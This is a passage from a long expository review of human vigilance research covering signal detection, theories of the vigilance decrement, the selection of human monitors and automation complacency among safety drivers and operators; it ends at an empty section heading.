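Observers also become more cautious when signals are rare. Baddeley and Colquhoun (1969), in *Signal Probability and Vigilance*, gave five groups the same 40-minute visual task. Every two seconds people saw a row of six discs and had to report when one was slightly larger than the rest. These signals appeared in 2, 6, 18, 24 or 36 per cent of the rows, depending on the group. Groups that saw more signals detected a higher percentage of them but also made more false reports. Signal frequency thus changed people's criterion but had little effect on their ability to tell the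 discs apart (d′). The criterion also rose somewhat during the session, more so when signals were rare, while d′ did not change.

Caution makes sense for an observer who wants to make as few errors as possible. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, and p is the share of events that are signals, the best criterion is:

c = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′

With a d′ of 2.68 and signals in 36 per cent of events, the best c is about 0.21. The observer then detects 87 per cent of signals and makes false alarms on 6 per cent of non-signals. With signals in only 2 per cent of events, the best c is 1.45, and the observer detects 46 per cent of them. Even an alert and accurate person using this c would therefore miss more than half the signals. Drivers have good reason to use a lower c, because failing to brake for a pedestrian is usually much worse than braking for nothing.

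The rarity of signals can explain a decline during the watch if people start out expecting more signals than come. Craig (1978) proposed that observers adjust until they make about as many reports as there are signals, which is called probability matching. If 50 of every 1,000 events are signals, the invented observer with 85 per cent hits and 5 per cent false alarms makes about 90 reports. With 70 per cent hits and 2 per cent false alarms, the observer makes 54, close to the number of signals. Craig reanalysed 30 published studies and found strong support for this kind of adjustment. Fraulini and colleagues counter that Craig regarded the adjustment as a by-product of poor training, which they do not consider typical of vigilance experiments.

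### Choosing a remedy

An employer can make people less cautious about reporting signals by adding test signals or by softening the consequences of a false alarm for the person who reports it. Some of the Chinese companies did something similar when they told safety drivers to take over as soon as they had any doubt. The drawback is more false alarms. If the invented observer with 70 per cent hits and 2 per cent false alarms went back to the original c of 0.30, hits would rise to about 84 per cent and false alarms to about 6 per cent.

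If sensitivity is the problem, a lower cutoff would bring more false alarms without making signals easier to distinguish. Designers can make the signal stronger or longer, or show the normal value beside the current one so that nobody has to remember it. None of this helps much during a lapse, when the person needs a rest, a colleague who is also watching or a warning that captures attention. Lapses matter most when the failure is obvious. If the car swerves sharply, even a slightly cautious or insensitive driver would notice, but a driver whose mind is elsewhere may react late.

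Some remedies may work in more than one way. *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* describes an 18-minute task in which some participants received feedback. From the first block to the last, d′ fell by 1.09 standard deviations of the individual changes without feedback and by 0.40 with it. Feedback also reduced the shift towards caution. Because the researchers calculated both measures from hits and false alarms, fewer lapses could account for part of either improvement.

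## Explanations of the decrement

Counts of hits, false alarms and lapses show how an observer's judgements change during a watch, but not why. Lapses might become more frequent because the observer is exhausted or bored, or because watching no longer seems worth the effort. *The vigilance decrement* reports that psychologists have proposed many explanations, often based on the ideas current at the time. The editorial *Advances in vigilance research* (2026), by Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, still lists the cause among the field's central open questions after more than 75 years of research.

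### Four accounts

According to the resource-depletion account, watching is demanding work. In *Vigilance requires hard mental work and is stressful*, Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews (2008) argue that every judgement draws on a limited supply of mental resources, which a continuous watch gives the observer no time to replenish. Helton and Russell (2015), in *Rest is best*, say that resource theorists mean particular mental processes, especially those of working memory, which holds information in mind while a person uses it. They are replying to critics who have sometimes equated these resources with willpower.

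Researchers traditionally regarded vigilance tasks as tedious but undemanding, and attributed the decline in performance to low arousal. In 1997 Robertson, Manly and colleagues proposed that the monotony of a repetitive task leads people to respond by routine and withdraw effort, a state they called mindlessness. Smallwood and other researchers on mind wandering added that the attention withdrawn from the task goes to the person's own thoughts.

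Thomson, Besner and Smilek drew on both depletion and mind wandering in *A Resource-Control Account of Sustained Attention* (2015). They hold that a person's resources stay constant during a watch, but that the mind wanders unless the person exerts executive control, the ability to keep attention on a goal despite distractions. As this control weakens, more of the resources go to mind wandering. Performance on a simple task may not decline, because the task doesn't need all of the person's resources.

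In 2013 Kurzban, Duckworth, Kable and Myers proposed an opportunity-cost model of mental effort in general. A person can attend to only a few tasks at once, so monitoring a display means giving up other uses of that attention. When the alternatives seem more valuable, the task feels effortful and the person shifts attention elsewhere. In this model, the shift doesn't result from a depleted mental resource, and the person may weigh the alternatives unconsciously.

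| Account | What changes during the watch | Distinctive prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Resource depletion | The supply of resources runs low | An interruption helps less the more it uses the same resources as the watch |
| Mindlessness and mind wandering | Attention drifts because the task is dull | People put less effort into a more routine task |
| Resource control | Control over attention weakens | People whose control holds up show no decline |
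| Opportunity cost | Other uses of attention become more attractive by comparison | Performance holds up while the stakes stay high |

### Is a dull watch hard work?

In *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness*, Grier, Warm and colleagues (2003) asked 64 students to inspect images of electronic parts for 50 minutes, at 20 images a minute. Each image showed a large dot between two small ones, and a part was damaged if one of the small dots lay too far out, as it did in 5 per cent of images. Half the students pressed a key for each damaged part. The others pressed for every good part and held back for damaged ones, a format that Robertson's group had devised to encourage mindlessness.

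Afterwards, 16 students in each group rated their mental workload on a scale from 0 to 100. The two groups' averages were almost identical, near the top of the scale and far above the average for students who had sorted cards for four minutes. The rest completed a stress questionnaire before and after the task. Both groups ended up more distressed and less engaged than a large British comparison sample. Their worry about how well they were doing rose from 0.20 standard deviations below that sample's average to 0.56 above it. Detections fell in both groups, but less in the supposedly mindless group, which also made more false alarms (15.8 per cent against 3.0).

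These ratings count against the claim that observers stop trying. Mindlessness theorists answer that switching from a mindless state back to a mindful one takes effort (Guidetti, Speelman and Bouhlas, 2023, *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance*). A single rating after 50 minutes cannot separate the effort of judging dots from the effort of staying interested in them, and a bored person would also report low engagement. High workload ratings also don't favour depletion over resource control or opportunity cost, because a long watch should feel effortful under both of those accounts too.

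Reports of mind wandering are harder for the depletion account to explain. According to Guidetti and colleagues, the account implies that unrelated thoughts should become rarer during a watch, presumably because daydreaming uses some of the same dwindling resources. But *Vigilance decrement and mind-wandering in sustained attention tasks* (2023) describes a typical pattern in which people make more errors and report more unrelated thoughts as time goes on. Helton and Russell caution that interrupting people to ask about their thoughts may prompt them to daydream, while asking afterwards relies on memory. Errors and daydreams could also rise together because a tired person finds both harder to prevent.

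Low arousal has less support as an explanation. Martin, Whittaker and Johnston (2022), in *Pupillometry and the vigilance decrement*, measured pupil size in two visual tasks, with 28 and 25 participants. The pupil's response to a target shrank as performance fell, but pupil size before the target, which many researchers take as a sign of general arousal, was not consistently related to performance. However, Martin and colleagues question whether these two measures reflect the brain's arousal system as directly as researchers have assumed.

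### Rest and other interruptions

Critics have long called the depletion account circular because its supporters treat the decline in performance as evidence that a resource has run low, then use the low resource to explain the decline. Helton and Russell tried to answer this objection by predicting which interruptions would help most.

In Helton and Russell's first experiment, 266 students watched an oval that flashed up 50 times a minute and pressed a key whenever it appeared 25 millimetres from the centre of the screen instead of 20. After just under two minutes, some rested with a countdown on the screen, some looked for a rare letter and some carried on, again for just under two minutes. Responses after this phase were slower than before it by 18 milliseconds in the rest group, 33 in the letter group and 70 in the group that had carried on. Sensitivity, measured with A′, rose in the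 rest group and fell in the other two.

The second experiment, with 521 students, had longer periods of watching and added two memory tasks as interruptions, one for letters and one for the positions of dots. The watch itself involved judging positions. If the depletion account is right, rest should therefore help most, followed by letter memory, which has least in common with the watch. Position memory and letter detection should come next, in either order, and continuing the watch without interruption should be worst.

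| Activity during the interruption | Change in A′ | Change in response time |
|---|---|---|
| Rest | +0.053 | −12 ms |
| Letter memory | +0.024 | +4 ms |
| Letter detection | +0.004 | +25 ms |
| Position memory | −0.011 | +18 ms |
| Carrying on with the watch | −0.043 | +41 ms |

Both measures followed the predicted order. Only two of the 120 possible orders would have matched, so Helton and Russell put the probability of a match by chance at 1.7 per cent. This makes the test look stricter than it was, because other accounts could also predict that rest would help most and carrying on would help least. With those two places fixed, only six orders remain, two of which match, so the remaining part of the prediction had a one-in-three chance of success on either measure.

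Helton and Russell argue that if monotony caused the decrement, rest should not have been the most effective interruption, because watching a countdown is hardly more stimulating than doing a memory task. They concede that daydreaming may have made the rest less monotonous, but say this would not explain how the other interruptions ranked. An opportunity-cost theorist could similarly say that rest frees attention for whatever the person would rather think about. Helton and Russell also acknowledge that the interruptions may have differed simply in how much work they required. The experiment lasted only about seven minutes after practice, so the interruptions might rank differently in an hour-long watch.

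Resource theorists have also tested whether an added memory load makes the decline worse, with mixed results. In 2004 Caggiano and Parasuraman found that performance on a spatial vigilance task declined when people also had to remember spatial information, but not when they had to remember verbal information. Helton and Russell later found that both kinds of memory load worsened the decline, which suggests that the tasks draw partly on the same mental resources.

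The most recent test went against the resource theorists' expectation. In *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* (Curley, Rhodes and colleagues, 2026), 30 adults judged pairs of lines 1,600 times over two days. In one version they compared the two lines with each other, and in the other they compared both with a remembered length. The researchers predicted more false alarms when people had to use memory, but found fewer. Overall accuracy and response times changed at similar rates in the two versions. Computer simulations by the same researchers suggest that keeping the length in mind prepares people before the lines appear. The experiment was small, but Gartenberg and colleagues also found that a memory demand did not make their simulated air traffic controllers decline faster.

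### Paying people to keep watching

Monetary rewards offer another way to separate the accounts, since they might change what people choose to attend to but should not restore a depleted resource. Esterman's group had earlier found that rewards improved performance throughout a ten-minute task without reducing the decline. This seemed to support depletion, but the group noticed another explanation. If people gain or lose a little money at each mistake, the amount still at stake shrinks as the task goes on, so paying attention becomes less worthwhile.

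Esterman, Grosso and colleagues (2016), in *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement*, therefore kept the stake constant. People watched photographs that blended into one another every 0.8 seconds. They pressed a key for city scenes and held back for mountains, which made up 10 per cent of the images. Everyone began with $18. In the small-loss version, each wrong press for a mountain cost 25 cents. In the large-loss version, people would lose all $18 if they pressed for one mountain outlined in green. The researchers told participants that this mountain would appear at a random time, but it always appeared after ten minutes, and they analysed only performance before that point.

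Four groups each did two ten-minute tasks, and the analysis included 17 or 18 people from each group. The table gives the average change in sensitivity (d′) per minute.

| First task | Change per minute | Second task | Change per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small losses | −0.08 | Large loss | −0.01 |
| Large loss | −0.11 | Small losses | −0.07 |
| No money | −0.11 | Large loss | 0.00 |
| Large loss | −0.03 | Large loss | +0.02 |

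A change of −0.08 a minute is a loss of 0.8 over ten minutes. None of the three groups that did the large-loss version second showed a significant decline. Practice alone cannot explain this, because the group that did the small-loss version second still declined. The large loss prevented a decline less reliably when it came first. One group declined clearly, and the small decline in the other could have been chance.

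Esterman and colleagues conclude that depletion cannot be the whole explanation and the results fit the opportunity-cost model better. But they accept that the model does not easily explain why one group declined despite the large stake. A new task might demand more working memory and so deplete resources that a practised person can spare. They also acknowledge that a decline might have appeared if the large-loss task had lasted longer.

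Rewards can also help after a long session. Hopstaken and colleagues found that performance and the pupil's response to each stimulus declined over two hours, but both recovered when the researchers offered an incentive. Reteig and colleagues announced an unexpected reward after an hour and found only a partial recovery.

Any recovery is hard to explain if people have nothing left. Defenders of depletion can reply that people hold some energy in reserve. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* describes one such proposal, in which brain cells draw on glycogen, a stored form of glucose, only if the task seems worth it. According to the review, researchers have yet to establish whether these energy stores cause the decline. If people can choose when to use a reserve, the depletion account is also hard to distinguish from the opportunity-cost model.

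### Whether control weakens too

Testing the resource-control account requires measuring executive control and vigilance in the same session. In *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement*, Luna, Tortajada and colleagues (2022) did this by analysing existing data from 589 of the 617 people who had completed a 33-minute computer task. On most trials, people reported which way the middle arrow in a row pointed while ignoring the arrows beside it, which sometimes pointed the other way. The researchers measured executive control by how much these conflicting arrows slowed people down or caused mistakes. On other trials, people had to notice that the middle arrow was out of line, or stop a running counter as fast as they could.

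Executive control weakened during the session, and people detected fewer displaced arrows. The correlation between the two changes was only −0.14, so one change would account for about 2 per cent of the variation in the other. People whose control did not weaken also detected fewer arrows over time, but their decline was smaller. Results for the counter were inconsistent, both within this data set and in a separate one from 340 people.

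Luna and colleagues conclude that something besides weakening control must contribute to the decrement. Supporters of the account can point out that the estimates of how each person's control changed were unreliable, which would make a real relationship look weaker. The data also included no reports of mind wandering, so the researchers could not test whether attention shifted to it, as the account predicts.

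Two other studies found no support for the resource-control account. Zholdassova and colleagues saw no decline in executive control during a long task, but Luna and colleagues object that the task is unsuitable for studying vigilance because people often improve at it with practice. Satterfield and colleagues tried to deplete people's executive control before a watch but found no effect on their performance.

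The account also has to explain why control would weaken if resources remain constant. Its proponents suggest that people adopt less effortful strategies as they adjust to how rarely a signal appears. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* calls this explanation somewhat abstract and treats the opportunity-cost model as one way to make it more concrete.

### What holds without a winning theory

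People rate laboratory vigilance tasks as hard work, whichever account of the decrement is right. An employer should therefore not assume that someone is rested after an uneventful hour at a display. A break makes sense under all four accounts, although for different reasons.

Giving the monitor more to do is harder to justify from theory alone. Extra work should worsen the decline if the depletion account is right, but it might help if the mindlessness account is right. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* cites evidence for both. In some studies, performance declined more as the task became more demanding, while in others people did better with two tasks than with one undemanding task. An experiment that compared three levels of demand found a pronounced decline at the low and high levels but none at the middle level, though a later study did not reproduce this pattern. Even if a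 best level exists, it probably differs between people and jobs.

Motivation also affects performance, so results from unpaid students may not apply directly to people with a lot to lose. The psychologist Peter Hancock argues that the decrement arises because someone else imposes the watch on the observer. The review cites a study in which people inspecting mammograms did not get worse at detecting signs of cancer over time. But it also cites studies of automated driving and military surveillance in which detection did decline, so the problem is not confined to artificial tasks.

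High stakes may not be enough to keep a passive monitor attentive. In Esterman and colleagues' large-loss task, people stood to lose $18 and knew that the decisive image would appear within minutes. The Google employees who fell asleep in self-driving cars were risking much more, but a driver whose car has driven well for weeks has little reason to expect a failure in the next ten minutes. On an opportunity-cost account, attention should depend on how likely a failure seems as well as on how bad it would be.

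No single account fits all these results, and some recent models combine several accounts. Curley and colleagues describe a model in which people take very brief rests from an effortful task, and the urge to rest grows with time. When fatigued, people can try harder or accept worse performance to save effort. The model does not yet specify how the brain chooses between the two.

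## Individual differences and the selection of monitors

Group averages can hide large differences between people. *Dopaminergic Polymorphisms Associated with Time-on-Task Declines and Fatigue* describes 332 young adults who spent 20 minutes on the psychomotor vigilance task, in which people respond as fast as they can whenever a signal appears. On average, they responded 14.2 per cent more slowly in the last four minutes than in the first four. The person who declined most took twice as long to respond by the end, while another became 12.9 per cent faster.

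An employer could use such differences to choose monitors, but only if people who do well on a test also do well when retested later and on a real watch.

### Whether good monitors stay good

Researchers measure how stable a score is by testing people twice and correlating the results. A test-retest reliability of 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position in the group, and a reliability of 0 would mean that the first score did not help predict the second. *Test-retest reliability for common tasks in vision science* collects reliability figures from earlier studies. *An Investigation of the Acute Effects of Oligofructose-Enriched Inulin*, a nutrition trial that included a vigilance task, reports two more.

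| Task | Measure | Test-retest reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous performance task | Misses | 0.42 |
| Continuous performance task | False alarms | 0.51, 0.72 and 0.73 in three studies |
| Digit vigilance test | Time taken | 0.83 |
| Vigilance task in the nutrition trial | False alarms | 0.5 |
| Simple reaction time in the nutrition trial | Response time | 0.8 |

Speed is fairly repeatable, more so than errors. Misses, the errors that matter most when a person backs up automation, have the lowest reliability. One reason may be that most people miss few signals in a short test, so one or two unlucky moments can change their rank. With a reliability of 0.42, applicants who score one standard deviation better than average will score only 0.42 standard deviations better, on average, the next time. The rest of their advantage came from luck or temporary conditions, such as a good night's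 sleep.

Low scores may be easier to reproduce than these figures suggest. In *Stability of Attention Performance of Adults with ADHD over Time*, adults with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder took tests of selective attention and vigilance three times, a month apart. Their scores stayed relatively stable, and so did whether each score was classified as below average. An employer could perhaps screen out very poor monitors more reliably than it could identify the best, though a clinical group may not resemble a pool of applicants.

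Performance on one vigilance task only weakly predicts performance on another. *Sustained-Paced Finger Tapping* compared people's lapses while tapping at a steady pace with their performance on a more conventional attention task. People who had more lapses in tapping also missed more targets, but the correlation was only 0.34, so one score accounts for about 11 per cent of the variation in the other. The National Academies chapter reports that correlations between watching and listening tasks are often low or not significant, and that they rise when both tasks require the same kind of judgement. A listening test could therefore be a poor way to choose people who will watch a screen.

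Vigilance may also involve more than one ability. Luna and colleagues cite earlier evidence that how fast people stop the running counter in their task varies with sleep and stimulants such as caffeine, whereas noticing the displaced arrow has more to do with executive control. Electrical stimulation of the brain reduced the decline in noticing the arrow but not in stopping the counter. Someone who reacts quickly to an alarm may be no better than average at spotting a subtle fault. The driver of a Level 3 car mostly needs to react quickly to alarms, while a safety driver needs both skills.

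### Overall level and rate of decline

An employer might prefer people whose detections fall least during a watch, but a person's rate of decline is hard to measure. The obvious method is to subtract the score at the end from the score at the start. If r is the reliability of each score, s is the correlation between them, and scores vary equally at both times, then:

reliability of the change = (r − s) / (1 − s)

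reliability of the average = (r + s) / (1 + s)

People who start well tend to finish well, so the correlation between early and late scores, s, is usually high. If each score has a reliability, r, of 0.8 and s is 0.7, the average of the two scores has a reliability of 0.88, but the change between them has a reliability of only 0.33. Subtracting one score from the other removes most of the stable differences between people but keeps the random error in both scores.

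Published results fit this pattern. Luna and colleagues consider the reliability of most of their estimates of individual decline problematic, and they consider overall scores on their task more reliable. *The applicability of a cueing paradigm to study individual differences* reports a similar contrast for the slope of performance over distance from the point a person is attending to, rather than over time. Over two weeks, people's overall scores correlated above 0.6, but their slopes correlated only 0.27 for accuracy and 0.33 for response time.

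A single watch can therefore exaggerate how much people differ in their decline. In *An investigation of cardiac vagal tone over time*, the group as a whole got worse from the first block of a vigilance task to the third, but one-third to two-thirds of the participants improved. Some of them may have sustained their performance better, and others may just have had a poor first block. Robison, Flores and Rudd, in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, found that allowing each person a separate rate of decline did not improve the fit of some statistical models.

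Performance varied widely among the 332 people who took the 20-minute test. Before the analysis, the researchers excluded seven people who had made more than 20 lapses or false alarms because they suspected them of ignoring the instructions, although an employer selecting monitors would want to know about such people.

An employer can select monitors by their detection rate in the last half-hour of a two-hour test, without calculating how fast each person declined. The last half-hour's rate already depends both on how well a person started and on how far their performance fell.

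### Ability and motivation

Cognitive ability weakly predicts vigilance. Robison and colleagues asked students to press a key whenever a 0 flashed among Ds and backward Ds, at about 58 characters a minute. The students also took three reasoning tests: completing geometrical patterns, continuing series of numbers and finding the odd one out among sets of letters. Their combined reasoning score correlated with d′, a measure of how well they told the characters apart, at 0.25 in one experiment and 0.19 in another. Reasoning therefore accounted for about 4 to 6 per cent of the variation in d′. Robison and colleagues also cite earlier work in which people with greater working memory capacity tended to do better on tests of sustained attention.

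Motivation did at least as well. Students rated their motivation on a nine-point scale, and the ratings correlated with d′ at 0.24, 0.43 and 0.30 in three experiments. In the first two, the students gave the rating after some practice but before the watch began. Claypoole and colleagues also single out task engagement, roughly how energetic, interested and focused a person feels about the task, among the personal characteristics that influence vigilance. *Examining the association between vigilance and mind wandering* adds stress and the tendency to mind-wander as reasons why some people decline more than others.

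These findings are hard to use in hiring. Students have little reason to lie about their motivation, whereas nearly every applicant will claim to be motivated. Motivation and engagement also change from day to day, so a rating may be more useful for deciding whether someone should start a particular shift. Questionnaires on extraversion, conscientiousness or proneness to boredom also depend on what applicants know about themselves and are willing to admit, so an employer would have to check the answers against how many signals people detect.

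### When feedback makes ability matter less

Robison and colleagues originally set out to test whether feedback reduces the vigilance decrement. In their first experiment, 595 students at the University of Texas at Arlington and Arizona State University did a nine-minute task in five blocks, and about half of them saw their accuracy after each block. Without feedback, d′ fell between the first and last blocks by 0.60 standard deviations of the individual changes. With feedback it hardly changed, partly because scores rose after the first feedback screen. From the second block onwards, d′ fell by 0.27 standard deviations with feedback and 0.50 without it. The decline was also smaller with feedback in the 18-minute experiment described earlier, which had 99 students.

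The third experiment gave almost the same 18-minute task to 281 students at the University of Notre Dame, and feedback made no detectable difference. Performance declined in every group, and motivation fell equally with and without feedback. Robison and colleagues noticed that Notre Dame admits about 12 per cent of its applicants, compared with 81 and 90 per cent at the other two universities. Notre Dame students also scored 1.14 standard deviations higher on the reasoning tests and did better on the vigilance task.

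When Robison and colleagues added the reasoning scores to their analysis, they found that feedback had helped the lowest scorers most and the highest scorers hardly at all. The performance of students who reasoned better also declined less. These students may notice their own slips, so a screen reporting their accuracy gives them little new information. Or the screen may help by reminding people of the task's goal, which better reasoners keep in mind anyway.

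The researchers looked for this pattern only after the third experiment did not show the expected effect. The students at Notre Dame also worked in a different laboratory and may have differed in ways other than reasoning. A new experiment would need to recruit people of widely varying ability at one site and assign feedback at random.

If the pattern holds up, selecting monitors for reasoning ability and giving them feedback would each help less if an employer already did the other. The combined benefit would therefore be smaller than the sum of the two separate benefits.

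### Age

Older applicants are not obviously worse monitors. In *Sustained Attention Across the Life Span in a Sample of 10,000*, Fortenbaugh, DeGutis and colleagues (2015) tested 10,430 people on a version of the picture task that Esterman and colleagues used. According to the summary in *Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation*, d′ rose gradually through young adulthood, peaked in the early forties and then gradually fell. Differences between generations may have contributed to this pattern, because the study compared people of different ages rather than following the same people for decades.

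Older participants also responded more cautiously. In Esterman and colleagues' version of the task, people press a key for ordinary scenes, so a cautious person hesitates over ordinary scenes, which may not be the same as being reluctant to report a fault.

Robison (2022) measured response times and pupil size in younger and older adults and asked them about thoughts unrelated to the task. Older adults responded slightly more slowly overall but showed no vigilance decrement, and they reported fewer unrelated thoughts. Older people who volunteer for such a study may be unusually healthy or keen, which could explain part of the difference. Even so, an upper age limit would exclude many people who can sustain attention well. However, a slightly slower response may matter more to a driver with only seconds to take over.

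### Coping with lost sleep

Sleep loss can greatly reduce detection. In a simulated radar task cited in the National Academies chapter, people detected every target after 6 hours awake but only 70 per cent after 66 hours. Some people cope with sleep loss much better than others. Researchers usually measure this difference with the psychomotor vigilance task, which the sleep scientist David Dinges invented. The *Foreword* to a collection in his honour describes it as a portable ten-minute test that requires no learning, and credits him with showing that vulnerability to sleep loss is a trait.

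*Healthy Adults Display Long-Term Trait-Like Neurobehavioral Resilience and Vulnerability to Sleep Loss* reports that people responded consistently when researchers deprived them of sleep again months or years later, both when they went whole nights without sleep and when their sleep was shortened. *Individual differences in physiologic measures are stable across repeated exposures* also describes stable differences between people on the psychomotor vigilance task when they went without sleep more than once. Some of that stability came from differences already present when people were rested, since agreement between occasions weakened once the researchers adjusted for these differences.

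Employers might be able to use a daytime test to predict how applicants will cope with sleep loss, since keeping them awake all night is rarely practical. *Using a Single Daytime Performance Test to Identify Most Individuals at High-Risk* began with data from 167 healthy people aged 18 to 30, who had lived in a laboratory for nine or ten days and taken the same tests every two hours while awake. The number of times their attention failed on a daytime test predicted how they responded to later sleep loss.

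*Classifying attentional vulnerability to total sleep deprivation using baseline features* describes a more elaborate attempt. Researchers ranked 160 people by how often, late in a long period awake, they took more than half a second to respond. They called the best 40 resilient and the worst 40 vulnerable, then looked for differences between the groups in 426 measures from each test that people had taken earlier, when rested. With so many measures and so few people, some measures will fit by chance, so a model of this kind has to be tested on people whose data were not used to build it.

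Asking applicants how well they cope with sleep loss is no substitute for testing them. According to *Genetic Markers of Differential Vulnerability to Sleep Loss in Adults*, numerous studies have found no relation between how resilient people say they are and how well they perform after losing sleep. Someone who feels fine after a short night may still be missing signals. Any test of resilience would be most useful for night work and irregular shifts, where monitors are more likely to lose sleep.

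### What selection can gain

How much an employer gains from a test depends on its validity, the correlation between test scores and later performance at work. If the relation is roughly a straight line, then:

gain in standard deviations = validity × mean standard score of those selected

A standard score is the number of standard deviations by which someone exceeds the average applicant. If scores follow a normal curve, the top 20 per cent of applicants have a mean standard score of 1.40. Selecting them with a test whose validity is 0.3 would raise average performance by 0.42 standard deviations (0.3 × 1.40). If applicants would detect 70 per cent of signals on average, with a standard deviation of 15 points, those selected would detect about 76 per cent (70 + 0.42 × 15).

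The next table applies the same invented average and spread to other cases.

| Validity of the test | Top half selected | Top 20% selected | Top 5% selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 72% | 74% | 76% |
| 0.3 | 74% | 76% | 79% |
| 0.5 | 76% | 80% | 85% |

A weak test can still be useful to an employer with many applicants, but it also selects many poor monitors. With a validity of 0.3, about a third of the top 20 per cent of scorers would detect fewer signals than the average applicant. Noticing is also only one of the three steps in the catch probability. If the monitor completes each of the other two steps nine times in ten, improving detection from 70 to 76 per cent raises the catch probability from about 57 to 62 per cent.

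The correlation of 0.25 between reasoning and d′ would put a reasoning test between the first two rows. However, it comes from students who took both tests in the same two-hour session. A score may be worse at predicting performance months later on a different and much longer watch.

### Checking a test against the job

An employer needs to know whether the people who score well, or who pass an examination such as SAE International's for test drivers, later catch more failures. This is hard to establish because serious failures are rare. Suppose a safety driver would catch 70 per cent of failures in the long run but meets only ten in a year. Chance alone would typically shift that year's catch rate by about 14 percentage points in either direction, almost as much as the 15 points by which drivers really differ.

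A test with a true validity of 0.3 would then correlate at only about 0.22 with the drivers' records. The employer would need records from about 160 drivers to have an 80 per cent chance of finding a statistically significant relation. It would also have records only for the people it hired, who differ less from one another than the applicants did, which would weaken the correlation further.

Air traffic controllers and operators of uncrewed aircraft pose the same problem if the failures that matter are rare. Airport screening is easier to study because an employer can plant a dummy weapon in the luggage and record whether the screener finds it. Dummy weapons give each screener a longer record, but screeners may find them more often than real threats if they come to expect them or recognise what they look like.

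### Testing people on the watch itself

Because performance on one vigilance task only weakly predicts performance on another, the best test may be a sample of the work. A company hiring safety drivers could show applicants recorded drives and ask them to report each mistake the car makes. The test would then use the same sense and the same kind of judgement as the job, with a similar amount happening. On simple tasks, the detection rate usually stops falling within 35 minutes, so an hour-long test would also measure how well an applicant performs after that point, which the ten-minute psychomotor vigilance task cannot do. The employer would also need to count false alarms, because otherwise applicants could pass by reporting everything.

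A test with more signals measures an applicant's detection rate more precisely. If the true rate is 70 per cent, the typical chance error is about 10 percentage points with 20 signals and about 5 with 80. But people report signals more readily when signals are common, as Baddeley and Colquhoun found with their rows of discs. With 80 signals in an hour, applicants would probably do better than they would on a real watch, and the top scorers might not be the people who do best when signals are rare.

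Spreading the signals over several days avoids some of this problem and reduces the effect of one bad night. If a single session has a reliability of 0.42, the average of four has a reliability of about 0.74. But four sessions cost four times as much, and many applicants may not come back for them.

An employer that selects monitors by work sample can reject people who would improve with training. Practice removed the decline for Fisk and Schneider's participants, so an untrained applicant's score may poorly predict how that person will perform after a month in the job. The employer could give the test at the end of training, but by then it would have paid to train the people it rejects.

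Applicants know that the test contains faults, and because they want the job, they look for them throughout the hour or two it lasts. No test of that length can reproduce months of watching a car that drives well. A safety driver who passed easily may be watching less carefully several months later.

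## Automation complacency

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its possible failures warrant, because it has worked so far. For example, a safety driver whose car has driven well for months may check the road less than on the first day, even when rested and at the start of a shift. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, a paper on a questionnaire that measures people's tendency towards complacency, finds three elements in most definitions: a person monitors an automated system, checks it less often than some standard requires, and performs worse as a result. Researchers have observed complacency in both experts and novices.

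### What counts as complacency

The vigilance decrement is a decline during a single watch, and it can occur without automation. In *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*, Rann and Almor (2025) found decrements within about 12 minutes among people who did a driving-like tracking task while responding to targets, with no automated system to rely on. Complacency, by contrast, depends on a person's history with a system, so it can be present in the first minute of a shift. A break may restore someone's vigilance, but it doesn't change the system's good record, which is what made them complacent.

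Automation bias means following a machine's wrong advice. Suppose a navigation system directs a driver the wrong way down a one-way street. A complacent driver turns without checking for a sign, whereas a driver with automation bias may see the sign and still trust the system. Complacency and automation bias overlap when someone follows bad advice because they did not check it, and *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* counts such errors among the results of complacency.

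High trust in a system isn't complacency if the system is reliable enough to deserve it. Suppose a control-room operator checks a pump every ten minutes, which is as often as its record, the harm a failure would cause and the operator's other duties justify. If the pump fails two minutes after a check and causes damage before the next one, the operator has missed its only failure in years but was not complacent. A colleague who never checks the pump is complacent even if it never fails. Worse performance, the third element in the usual definition, is therefore a poor test of complacency because it depends partly on luck.

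### The first experiments

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published the first experimental evidence of complacency in 1993. Twenty-four non-pilots used a simplified flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. They did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand, while an automated system watched the engine gauges and corrected faults. Sometimes the automation missed a fault, and the participant had to notice it.

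The gauges developed 16 faults every ten minutes. For some participants, the automation always corrected the same share of them, either 87.5 or 56.25 per cent, so it missed either two or seven faults every ten minutes. For the rest, it alternated between these two levels. Participants with variable automation detected 82 per cent of the faults that the automation missed, compared with 33 per cent for those with constant automation. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes under automation.

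Over the whole experiment, the automation failed about equally often in the two conditions, so the rarity of failures cannot explain this gap. At the lower constant level of reliability, a failure occurred roughly every 86 seconds. Participants apparently relied on the automation because its behaviour was steady, even though it was often wrong. However, few employers would install a system that missed nearly half of all faults. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites evidence that automated aids may be worse than no aid when their reliability falls below about 70 to 75 per cent.

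In a second experiment, people only monitored the gauges. They detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. The first experiment's result is therefore harder to apply to someone whose only duty is monitoring. Such a person may detect failures well at first, as these participants did, but miss them later because of the vigilance decrement. A driver who picks up a telephone, however, takes on a competing task, as participants had in the first experiment.

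Two or seven failures every ten minutes is still a very high rate. In 1996 Molloy and Parasuraman therefore made the automation fail only once in a half-hour session, either early or late. People were less likely to detect the failure if they had other tasks, and less likely to detect it late in the session than early. The second finding could reflect either complacency or a vigilance decrement, because by the time of a late failure people have watched for longer and have also seen the automation work for longer. To separate these explanations, an experimenter could give two groups the same amount of experience with the automation and let only one group rest just before the failure.

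Bailey and Scerbo (2007) had participants wait across three sessions for a single failure. In two studies, people did a manual flight task while monitoring several simulated aircraft displays. They monitored less well when the system was more reliable, and those who trusted it more monitored it less well. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes another experiment in which people detected more failures as reliability fell, but even at the lowest levels of reliability they did worse than people who did the task by hand.

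### When checking less is reasonable

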